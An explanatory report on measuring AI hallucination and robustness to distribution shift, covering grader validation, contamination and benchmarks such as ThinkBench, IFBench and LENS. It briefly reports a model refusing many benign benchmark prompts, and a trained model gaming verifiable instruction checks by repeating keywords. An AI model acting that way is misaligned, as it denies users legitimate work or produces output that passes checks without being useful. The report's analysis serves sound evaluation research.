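Validating a grader can require a lot of human marking. A random sample of 1,000 answers with a 5% hallucination rate contains only about 50 hallucinations. If the grader catches 45 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Testers can reduce the marking needed by sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately, then weighting the results by how common each group is. They must include unflagged answers because these contain the hallucinations that the grader missed.

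*Humanity's First Exam* used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. Claude Fable 5.2 checked a sample of the answers marked wrong and judged that in about 3% of them the verdict might be mistaken or the answer at least defensible. This suggests that the grader seldom failed a good answer, though the auditor was itself a model. The audit did not cover answers that had passed, so it can't show how often the grader accepted a bad one.

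Human marks can also be wrong. On the final set of original prompts in that test, people gave wrong answers 9% of the time, even though the researchers had chosen the prompts to be easy. The researchers also dropped 115 of 251 families in a quality check, for reasons including ambiguous prompts and incorrect reference answers. For hard factual questions, a tester should have at least two people mark each answer independently and have an expert settle disagreements.

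### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose that a grader catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 3% of sound answers. For every 1,000 answers, it would give these results on average:

| True hallucination rate | Hallucinations caught | Sound answers flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 36 | 29 | 6.5% |
| 8% | 72 | 28 | 10.0% |

One model hallucinates twice as often as the other, but its measured rate is only about one and a half times as high, because even a model that never hallucinated would have a measured rate of 3%.

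If s is the grader's sensitivity, f its false alarm rate and q the measured rate, the true rate is

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

For a measured rate of 6.48%, this gives (0.0648 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.04, or 4%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results.

The corrected rate is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate were 2% instead of 3%, the same measured rate would mean a true rate of 5.1%, and if it were 4%, the true rate would be 2.9%. Estimating the false alarm rate to within one percentage point would require people to mark about 1,100 sound answers. The formula can give a negative result when the measured rate is below the estimated false alarm rate. The correction also widens the margin of error, by about 15% in this example, before including any uncertainty about the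 grader.

The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate for both models. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 4% of their answers, but the grader wrongly flags 3% of one model's sound answers and 6% of the other's. Their measured rates would be 6.5% and 9.4%. Testing on more questions would only make this false difference look more certain.

### Does a grader's accuracy carry over?

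In their study of hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. They therefore warn against taking a grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate from a published benchmark.

Benchmarks get their hallucinations in different ways. Some collect mistakes that models made in ordinary tasks. PsiloQA induces them by withholding the text a model needs to answer a question, while HADES alters source text to create errors. A detector could do well on altered text by picking up traces of the editing, then miss the errors that models make on their own. Training a detector on more labelled examples often improves its accuracy on similar material but makes it transfer less well to other models and subjects.

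Benchmarks also mark errors in different units, such as words, sentences or whole responses. In one illustration, the same prediction about where a hallucination occurs scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit and the matching metric.

Belikova and Rykov also examined 154 English examples in which several people had marked the hallucinated text. They treated one person's marks as a prediction and compared them with the majority of the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.65 for overlapping characters but 0.29 for exactly matching passages. A detector's low score may therefore partly reflect disagreement among people about where an error begins and ends.

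This experiment concerns ways of scoring and does not measure how much accuracy a detector loses on a new benchmark. The argument about construction is still a good reason to validate a grader on answers from the test it will grade.

Some figures, such as the share of a grader's flags that are correct, change between benchmarks even if the grader works equally well on both. Suppose the grader with 90% sensitivity and a 3% false alarm rate marks a benchmark in which half the answers contain hallucinations. About 97% of its flags will be correct. If only 4% of answers contain hallucinations, the figure falls to 56%, because the grader has fewer hallucinations to flag and more sound answers to flag by mistake.

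### Graders that favour some models

A grader may be less accurate for some models than for others, perhaps because it gives higher scores to writing like its own or because answers differ in length. If it checks every claim, longer answers are more likely to trigger a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 0.15% per claim, it would wrongly flag about 3% of sound answers with 20 claims and 6% of those with 40. A grader that gives a single mark for overall quality could instead score long answers too highly because they look thorough.

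Kelly and colleagues' study offers a limited check for favouritism between model families. Claude Fable 5.2 labelled the failed answers by cause and by whether the model had hedged, for example by expressing doubt or offering alternatives. The researchers then repeated the labelling with Gemini 4 Carbon. Both graders were among the models tested.

The two graders chose the same cause for 84% of the cases, with a κ of 0.81. They differed more on hedging:

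| Developer of the tested models | Hedged, according to Claude Fable 5.2 | Hedged, according to Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39% | 26% |
| Google | 14% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 7% | 6% |

The order is the same in both columns, and Anthropic's figure is between 2.5 and 3 times Google's in each. Claude seems to have applied a broader definition of hedging to both companies' models, so these figures show little sign of favouritism. But a grader might label hedging fairly and still be lenient about false statements from models in its own family.

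Graders have less opportunity for favouritism on tests with short answers and a fixed key than on open-ended ones. The original grader for AA-Omniscience, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked answers from a version of the same model, and that version still had one of the higher hallucination rates. This rules out extreme favouritism, but not a bias of a point or two.

A tester can check whether the grader is biased toward one model by having people label a sample of each model's answers, then calculating the grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate separately for each model. Using a second grader from another company is cheaper, but the two graders can share the same weakness.

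When two models score close together, people should first mark the answers to the questions on which the grader gave the models different verdicts. In the example with 500 questions there were only 20 of these, so people would have 40 answers to mark. With a false alarm rate of 3%, the grader would wrongly flag about 14 of each model's sound answers, enough to create or erase a split of 15 to 5. People should also mark a sample of the other 480 questions, since the grader may have missed the same kind of hallucination in both models' answers or flagged sound answers from both.

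## How is performance outside the training domain measured?

Developers seldom disclose their web-scale training data, so outsiders cannot be certain what lies beyond a leading model's training domain. A tester who picks an obscure subject is guessing that the training data contains little about it, and that guess can be wrong if a few enthusiasts have published a detailed website on the subject.

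Testing models on unfamiliar data was easier when training sets were smaller. In image recognition, researchers used to train models on a fixed set of labelled photographs and test their robustness with blurred or compressed copies. *LAION-C*, a newer image benchmark, is based on the observation that web-scale training sets already contain many blurred and compressed pictures. A high score on the older tests may therefore not show that a model copes well with unfamiliar images, because it may have seen similar ones in training.

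Even when a model's training data is public, researchers may be unable to tell whether the model has already seen their test sets. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) had this problem when they tested OLMo2 in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. The amount of training text made it harder to search than they had expected, and indirect checks were mostly inconclusive.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives later. Suppose the insurance firm's model did well on staff questions in English about car and home policies. If the firm starts to insure ships, the subject shifts. If claims begin to arrive as photographed forms, the format shifts. If the firm opens an office in Tallinn, the language would shift. A new regulation would bring a shift over time, because the earlier data predates it. If customers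 start using the model themselves, the wording shifts, because a customer may write "roof thing" where staff would write "storm damage claim".

Several shifts often occur together. At the Tallinn office, the law and forms would be Estonian as well as the language, so a tester could not tell which of these caused a fall in accuracy. To find out, the tester has to change one thing at a time, for example by translating the original questions into Estonian without changing the law they cover.

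An attack is different, because someone designs the input to make the model fail. The failure rate depends on how long the attacker searched, so it is useful for judging security but does not predict how often ordinary users will see errors. The 2025 survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* separates the two, but it groups noisy prompts and long inputs with attacks. That is debatable, because customers can make typing errors or upload long contracts without trying to make the model fail.

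Results from artificial changes may not carry over to natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image models under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or simulated fog, at best weakly predicted robustness to unmodified photographs collected in a different way. Language models might behave differently, but the result is a reason not to judge whether a model is ready for new customers by how well it handles scrambled text.

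### What testers use in place of a known boundary

Since testers can't see the edge of the training domain, they use material that is probably outside it.

The surest way to test a model on something new is to use events after its knowledge cutoff. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test of medical models, uses the names of drugs approved in 2025, after the cutoffs of the models it covers. But a closed-book question about a new drug mainly tests whether the model abstains. To test skill, the tester has to put the new facts in the prompt or use new problems that need no new facts, such as this year's mathematics exam.

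Private or newly written questions prevent a model from repeating an answer from its training data, but the model may still have trained on many texts about the same subject. For example, a new question about the French Revolution concerns one of the most written-about events in history.

Testers can alter known problems by changing the names, setting or phrasing while keeping the answers the same, then compare the model's scores on the original and altered versions. A much lower score on the altered versions suggests that the model depended on the original wording. A similar score is weaker evidence that the model performs well outside its training domain, because the underlying problems are still familiar.

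Tests with unfamiliar instructions add an odd requirement to an ordinary task, such as writing a summary in which every fourth word is French. They measure how well a model controls its output under new rules, but not its knowledge of new subjects.

Specialist data, such as contracts or patient records, is closest to what many buyers need. However, a model may already be familiar with a specialist field, since courts and medical journals publish enormous amounts of text. Low scores may also reflect the difficulty of the field rather than its unfamiliarity. A firm's own unpublished documents are the best specialist data, though using them to estimate errors in practice takes some care.

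### How contamination spoils a test

All of these substitutes can fail because of contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting it, lists several forms, which are exact copies of a test question, paraphrases, the document the question is based on, and later discussion of the test. Each can raise scores by a different amount. A model can also memorize a question without using what it stored, so proving memorization does not establish that the score is inflated.

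*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes a milder form of contamination, in which the training data contains many tasks similar to the test questions but not the questions. A model trained on three school mathematics problems of one type may have to reason through a fourth, but after 10,000 it may be able to complete the next one as a familiar pattern.

Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs of whether a closed model has already seen the test questions. One method hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. The question doesn't reveal the exact wording of a wrong option, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen the original. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used this method on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three reproduced the hidden option much less often in newly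 generated questions than in three public benchmarks. They still sometimes reproduced it in the new questions, perhaps because the other options formed a pattern.

Searching the web for test questions is a poor way to detect whether models have memorized them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a popular collection of exam questions, by searching for the questions online and probing six models for signs of memorization. In science and technology subjects, the search missed about 38 percentage points of the memorization that the probes detected.

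The most worrying evidence concerns near-copies, which are training items that differ in wording from a test question but teach the model how to solve it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for near-copies in the training data of Olmo 3, another model with public data. They searched all the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of its pretraining text. They found at least one near-copy for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. Developers' filters look mainly for shared strings of text, and none of the filters the researchers tried removed more than about 6.5% of the near-copies.

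Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. When the rewritten questions made up only about 4 in every 10,000 training items, as in the real training data, the gain on unseen questions was still 10 to 11 points. Scores on other tests of similar skills mostly did not improve, but this evidence is weaker because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the test that the researchers paired with MuSR.

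This result weakens the contamination check that Artificial Analysis ran on AA-Omniscience, which compared scores on public and private questions. On a test like MuSR, the two scores would match even if training on the public questions had raised both by 20 points. The check is more reliable for factual recall, because learning which county one farm was in does not help a model locate another farm.

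Contamination also limits how long every substitute stays useful. This year's events will be in next year's training data, and once a tester publishes a set of altered problems or odd instructions, developers can train on them, deliberately or not.

### Three measures of robustness

Let F be a model's accuracy on familiar data and S its accuracy on shifted data. The simplest measure is S itself. A second is the drop, F − S. The third is effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues define as

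S − β(F),

where β(F) is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a typical model with familiar accuracy F.

To find β, a tester runs many ordinary models on both sets of data and fits a curve to the results. The usual curve, with accuracies written as fractions, is

β(x) = expit(w × logit(x) + b).

Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), expit is its inverse, and the tester chooses w and b to fit the data. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain means more. The results for ordinary image models fall close to a straight line on this scale.

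Suppose that w is 0.55 and b is −0.05. The baseline then predicts 76% for a model that scores 90% on familiar data, and 67% for one that scores 80%. Two models might compare as follows:

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | F | 90 | 80 |
| Accuracy on shifted data | S | 80 | 72 |
| Drop | F − S | 10 | 8 |
| Accuracy that the baseline predicts | β(F) | 76 | 67 |
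| Effective robustness | S − β(F) | +4 | +5 |

A has the higher accuracy on shifted data, while B has the smaller drop and the higher effective robustness. Both do better than a typical model with the same familiar score. (B's one-point lead in effective robustness would be well within the margin of error unless the test had several thousand questions.)

A is the better choice for a buyer who expects this shift, because it will give 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, while B will give 28. The drop in accuracy is more useful for planning. A firm that already uses B, with 80% accuracy on its current work, can expect about 8 more errors per 100 questions when it expands into the new domain. But the drop is a bad way to rank models, since a model that scores 20% on both sets has no drop.

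Effective robustness is mainly useful to developers and researchers who want to know whether a training method helps with shifts specifically, beyond improving the model overall. Even they need to check S, because, as Taori and colleagues point out, a method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both sets.

A buyer should not assume that B's effective robustness would help with other shifts. Boglioni and colleagues studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on one dataset, tested it on seven others at intervals during training, and subtracted the score predicted from its accuracy on familiar data. Doing better than predicted on one dataset sometimes went with doing better on another and sometimes with doing worse, and the same two datasets could give opposite results for different models. One version of OPT, an older model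 from Meta, scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The study covered only small models on a single task, so larger ones may be more consistent.

Effective robustness also depends on which data the tester calls familiar. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC. Each group seemed more robust when the other group's training data was treated as familiar. A model does worse on "familiar" data that it never trained on, so the baseline predicts a lower score for it on the shifted data, and its actual score looks impressive by comparison.

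Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from two familiar scores, x and y, one for each collection:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b).

On one set of shifted images, the apparent advantage of models trained on ImageNet fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. But this solution requires a test set that matches each model's training data, which outsiders can't build for language models whose data is undisclosed. They should therefore be wary of small differences in effective robustness between models from different companies.

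### BOSS and the early tests

Before general-purpose chatbots, researchers usually trained a language model on one dataset and tested it on another, so they knew which data was familiar to the model. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that many of these tests were too easy. One popular pairing used film reviews for both training and testing.

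In one experiment, a model trained to recognize positive, negative and neutral opinions in Amazon product reviews scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on film reviews from IMDb. A tester who used only IMDb would have concluded that the change of domain did no harm. But the model scored 47.4% on DynaSent, a collection of short sentences that includes some written to fool models.

Yuan and colleagues built a harder suite called BOSS. It has five tasks, including detecting toxic comments and answering questions about a passage, each with one familiar dataset and three shifted ones. The team chose shifted datasets that differed in meaning from the familiar one and preferred those that caused the largest drops in performance. This made the suite challenging, but it also favoured datasets that are hard in themselves.

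On BOSS, smaller models with plenty of training on the task did best on familiar data, while the large language models of the time, given examples in the prompt, did better on shifted data. Accuracy on shifted data did not always rise with accuracy on familiar data. In one pairing of datasets it fell at first and then recovered, so a straight-line baseline would have been misleading. BOSS is now mainly of historical interest, because all but one of its 20 datasets came from earlier published work and current models have probably trained on some of them.

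### ThinkBench

In *ThinkBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) altered known problems to test how much models relied on memory. They started with 500 problems from 1983 to 2023 from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. They added 30 AIME problems from 2024 and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond.

ThinkBench includes four altered versions of each original problem, 2,912 in total. For one version, language models move the problem to a new setting, and other models check that the meaning stays the same. For example, an equation with two unknowns becomes the same equation about the growth rates of two plant species. The other three versions add typing errors or irrelevant text, such as "true is true". ThinkBench takes these changes from research on attacks on language models, but typing errors are also common in ordinary use.

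The table gives the accuracy of four of the 16 models.

| Model | AIME 1983–2023 | Altered | AIME 2024 | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 92.2% | 83.4% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 82.8% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| o1-preview | 74.2% | 65.9% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 19.7% | 13.3% | 10.0% |

The average drop was 24.9% of the original score on the older problems and 11.8% on those from 2024. Huang and colleagues conclude that the older problems had leaked into the training data.

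But the scoring exaggerates the drops. For each problem, ThinkBench takes the worst result from the three versions with errors or irrelevant text and averages it with the result from the new setting. A model that gets a problem right 90% of the time, whatever the wording, will get all three versions right only 73% of the time, so its score for the altered problem will average about 81%. It will seem to lose 9 points even though the changes had no effect on it.

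The two averages also cover different models. Four weak models solved none of the 2024 problems, so they have no percentage drop there, but the average for the older problems includes their large drops. For the other 12 models, the average drop is 19.8% on the older problems and 11.8% on the 2024 problems. Because there are only 30 problems from 2024, a small change in the number solved can be a large percentage drop. Google's Gemma-2-27B solved one of them, and its altered score was equivalent to half a problem, which counts as a 50% drop. Without that model, the averages are 19.1% and 8.3%.

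The gap between old and new problems remains after both corrections, so leakage is still a good explanation. Even if leakage explains the gap, the 2024 problems may not have been new to every model. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini came out in 2025, so their training data could have included those problems.

More recent models are more robust to changes in how a problem is presented. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 changes to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, such as reversing words, writing the text around the edge of a rectangle, or mixing two problems together letter by letter. The prompts always explain how to undo the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 handled most of the changes, while open-weight models lost as much as 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude 4.6 Opus did badly mainly because it refused many of the prompts, which is a different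 problem for a buyer from faulty mathematics.

### IFBench

IFBench tests how well models follow unfamiliar instructions. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* because leading models, including some small ones, already scored above 80% on an older test, IFEval. IFEval uses only 25 types of requirement, such as a maximum number of sentences, and developers often made training data from the same types.

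IFBench tests models on 58 new types of requirement in seven categories, including counting, formatting and copying. For example, a response might need to contain two statements for every question, or use every standard punctuation mark at least once. Each of the 300 prompts combines a real, previously unpublished user request with one or more of these requirements. A short program checks the response, so the score does not depend on a grader's opinion. At launch in July 2025, most leading models scored below 50%.

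Scores have since risen substantially. Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The ranking differs from rankings of general capability. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, according to Ai2 (2026), which created IFBench. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index.

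The higher scores may come from training on similar instructions rather than from an improved ability to handle unfamiliar ones. *LIFT* (2026) notes that IFBench has a companion training set, which uses automatic checkers to reward a model during training. Its 29 types of requirement differ from the 58 in the test but exercise similar skills. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these 29 types and those in IFEval, its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. The 58 test types are also public, so a developer could train on them directly. Models from the same company tend to have similar scores, which may reflect how much each company trains for this skill.

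This kind of training can also make a model less useful. One trained model answered a question about a flower shop's profits by repeating the required keywords over and over. A buyer should therefore read an IFBench score together with a measure of response quality.

### LENS

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies shifts that occurred naturally, whereas the tests above use shifts that researchers designed. Its framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024.

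The researchers divided the English requests by date, by type of user and by place, and paired the groups to create 192 shifts. For each shift, they trained one copy of a small model on the original group's requests and another on the target group's, with OpenAI's responses as the examples to imitate. For instance, a model trained on requests from Tokyo and one trained on requests from California would both answer new requests from California. GPT-4o then judged which response was better. They repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

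| Shift | Model trained on other requests lost | Won | Similarity of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

(The remaining comparisons were ties. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of all the requests scored 0.96.)

Seegmiller and Preum report a 73% average loss, which means that the model from the original group lost 73% of contests on average, not that its accuracy fell by 73%. A model whose responses are always slightly worse would lose every contest. For shifts over time, the two models had similar results, partly because the other model's training data covered the earlier months as well as the later ones.

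The similarity figures did not predict how much each kind of shift hurt performance. Requests from different types of user were more alike than requests from different periods, but the loss rate across user types was twice as high. One possible reason is that heavy users often send the same template many times with small changes. A model trained on their requests may have seen near-copies of the test requests, which would give it an advantage that has little to do with understanding those users.

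The study is most relevant to firms that train a small model on their own customers' requests and then gain new customers. It is less relevant to large general-purpose models, whose developers train them on requests from many kinds of people.

### Harder questions or unfamiliar ones?

A lower score on shifted data may simply mean that the new questions are harder. This objection applies strongly to BOSS, whose selection process favoured datasets with large score drops, and to the scores reported at IFBench's launch, because that benchmark was deliberately designed to include difficult requirements. Researchers can answer it in several ways.

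One way to check whether a new test is harder than the original is to compare how well people do on each. Huang and colleagues report that the median human score on the AIME was 4.81 out of 15 in earlier years and 5.0 in 2024. The 2024 exam was evidently no harder for people, yet o1-preview's accuracy was 24 points lower on it than on the earlier exams. The margin of error on that gap is about 18 points, because there are only 30 problems from 2024. Taori and colleagues similarly relied on evidence that people did about equally well on the original and shifted photographs. Difficulty for people is an imperfect guide to difficulty for models, though, as models' failures on the easy tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* show.

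A stronger control gives the same questions to two models that differ only in their training. LENS does this, so the difficulty of the questions cannot explain its results. Pyatkin and colleagues used a similar control. For example, they trained one version of a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and another on limits of 1 to 20, then tested both on limits of 1 to 20. The version trained on a different range consistently did worse.

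Comparing a model's scores on altered problems with its scores on the originals controls for most of the difficulty, but the tester still needs to allow for chance variation in the scores. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that different changes to a prompt, such as replacing spaces with tabs, acted largely as interchangeable sources of noise. A tester should therefore run each original problem several times and score it by the same rule as the altered versions. In ThinkBench, that would mean taking the worst of three attempts at the original wording too.

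For shifts over time, a newer model can serve as the reference. Suppose an older model scores 80% on questions about events before its training cutoff and 60% on questions about later events, with the relevant facts supplied in the prompt. A newer model trained on data from both periods scores 85% and 77%. Its score drops 8 points, so about 8 points of the older model's 20-point drop probably come from the later questions being harder, and the other 12 from unfamiliarity. The estimate is rough because harder questions may lower a weaker model's score more, and because less has been written about recent events, so even the newer model may be less familiar with them.

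## Do models hallucinate more in unfamiliar domains?

A model usually has less knowledge of an unfamiliar domain, but it doesn't have to hallucinate more there. It can abstain if it detects that it lacks an answer, but it gives a false answer if it fails to detect this.

Suppose the insurance firm starts insuring ships. It tests two models on 100 questions about its existing work and 100 about marine insurance, and each model answers 30 fewer correctly on marine insurance.

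| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current work, either model | 80 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Marine insurance, model A | 50 | 12 | 38 | 24% |
| Marine insurance, model B | 50 | 38 | 12 | 76% |

On the unfamiliar subject, model A abstains on most of the additional questions it can't answer, so it gives only 4 more wrong answers than on the familiar one. Model B abstains on none of them and gives 30 more. The two models are equally accurate on each subject, so accuracy doesn't show this difference. The conditional rate does, but it is misleading about model A because it falls even though the model makes more mistakes. The firm needs to see the counts of wrong answers and abstentions in each domain.

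In KGHaluBench, Robertson and colleagues asked models for short overviews of randomly chosen subjects. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave a response that broadly matched the subject 38.8% of the time. Llama abstained on 31% of the questions and hallucinated on 30%, while Gemma abstained on 3% and hallucinated on 59%.

A model that knows more is not necessarily better at recognizing what it doesn't know. Fan and colleagues cite research by Ravichander and others, which found that larger models generally hallucinated less on tasks that called for an answer, but not always on tasks where the right response was to refuse.

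### Facts that appear only once

A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it must guess unless it saw the date in training. Kalai and colleagues use facts like birthdays to derive a minimum error rate for a model that has just finished pretraining.

Their argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of new birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen.

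This fraction is called the singleton rate, sr. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training statements, and E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday). The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. It is usually small after pretraining, because pretraining trains the model to match that text.

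With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the second and third terms subtract only about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so if δ is zero, the model must get at least 18% of the questions wrong. By the same theorem, some training algorithm can keep the error rate to about 20%, so the minimum is close to the best a model of this kind can achieve. With only 1 million statements, the third term grows to 12 points and the minimum falls to about 8%.

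The proof turns the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice the classifier's error rate. For people whose birthdays the model has never seen, the classifier does no better than chance and is wrong half the time, so nearly every birthday the model generates for them will be wrong.

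The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each question has one right answer that can be written in only one way, and that nothing else in the data gives a clue to that answer. A question about which county a farm is in fits these assumptions fairly well, but a question about what a contract clause means does not, because a model can work out the meaning from other knowledge.

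The theorem also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, so it covers rare facts inside the training domain but not questions unlike anything in it. Kalai and colleagues treat distribution shift as a separate cause of error. Their example is asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be unusual enough in training data to mislead some models.

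A model that would otherwise have to guess the birthdays it has never seen can avoid all errors by abstaining on exactly those questions. The formula accounts for this through δ. If the training text answers every question but the model abstains on a fifth of them, δ is 0.2, which cancels out the singleton rate and puts the minimum error rate below zero.

Kalai and colleagues call a model with a low δ "calibrated", meaning only that it matches its training text. A model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer has a high δ, even if its confidence matches how often it is right. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. A domain full of rare facts will limit what any model can recall, but later training can still teach it to abstain.

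### Obscure subjects and invented ones

In HalluHard's short questions, models hallucinated more about obscure artworks and research papers than about invented ones. Fan and colleagues used the same question templates for both, so the wording cannot explain the difference. The obscure items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

An invented paper is as unfamiliar as a paper can be, so hallucination evidently doesn't rise steadily with unfamiliarity. The risk seems greatest for subjects a model has seen a little about.

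KGHaluBench reports similar results. When GPT-5 attempted a question, its response failed to match the subject 8% of the time. In the responses that did match, it got wrong or left out 24% of the requested details. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 44% and 52%. Stronger models misidentify subjects far less often, but they improve less on the details. Recognising a subject may make a model more likely to answer even when it lacks the detail.

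Reasoning does not reliably help a model detect these gaps. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

### Subjects

When AA-Omniscience launched, models from three companies led its six domains. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A weaker model could also do well in one domain, as Grok 4 Fast did by coming seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

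Jackson and colleagues conclude that buyers should look at the domain they need. Their chart of these results scales the scores within each domain from the worst model to the best, so readers can use it to compare models within a domain but not to tell whether a given model hallucinates more in law than in health. The net score also combines knowledge with abstention, so a model could lead a domain by answering more questions correctly or by abstaining instead of answering wrongly.

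Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest net score across the six domains combined. Artificial Analysis still publishes a chart by domain, and another by programming language for the software questions. Small gaps within a domain mean little, because the current test averages 500 questions per domain, which gives a model with Fable 5.2's results a margin of error of about 6 points on its net score. Jackson and colleagues warn that the public questions alone are too few for comparisons by domain.

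HalluHard's main test allows comparisons between subjects for the same model. In all 15 configurations without web search, hallucination rates were higher for research papers and medical guidelines than for law. But the questions also differ in how hard their sources are to cite from memory. When Claude Opus 4.5 could search the web, its rates on the four subjects were all between 29% and 33%, so its gaps without search were probably due more to missing sources than to the subjects themselves. GPT-5.2 still did worse on research and medicine with search, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

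The short questions covered art, geography, history, research and science, and Fan and colleagues found no clear difference between subjects. But with only 50 questions per subject, chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 points between two subjects for one model, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Languages

A model may know a fact in one language and fail to recall it in another. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The answer, Tobias Meister, is well known in Germany and has an article in the German Wikipedia but not in the other 11. People checked the 384 original questions and their translations, and the models answered in all 12 languages without documents or search.

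Gemini 2.0 Pro did best overall, answering correctly in both the original language and the language of the question 42% of the time. Of the facts it got right in the original language, it also got 65% right in the language of the question. The rate varied by language pair, from 24% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian. Rates were higher for languages that share a script.

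The researchers then gave a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, increasing amounts of help. Its rate was 62% with no help, 70% when the prompt named the original language, and 96% when the prompt included the relevant text in that language. Evidently, the model could understand the questions and had stored some of the facts it failed to recall.

These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may transfer knowledge better. ECLeKTic also scores only correctness, so it shows that models can lose access to knowledge when asked in another language, but not whether they detect the failure.

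In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) asked 17 models 827 questions in Arabic, and people marked the responses. A confident false answer counted as a hallucination, but "I don't know" did not. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucination, at 25%, followed by Claude Opus 4 at 33%. Four models built for Arabic had rates between 69% and 85%, so specialising in the language did not make up for their other weaknesses.

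About 37% of the questions concerned Arab culture. One asks for the Bahraini name for a medium-sized fish of a particular species, and another for the payment that a pearl diver received in the middle of the season. Sixteen of the 17 models had a higher hallucination rate on the cultural questions than on the whole test. GPT-5's rate was 25% overall and 33% on cultural questions, and Claude Opus 4's was 33% overall and 45% on cultural questions. If these models lacked the answers to a larger share of the cultural questions, they didn't abstain often enough to prevent a higher hallucination rate.

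HalluScore has no matching set of English questions, so it cannot show that models hallucinate more in Arabic. Alansari and Luqman also kept many questions because models had hallucinated on them, which raises the rates. The cultural questions may also be harder.

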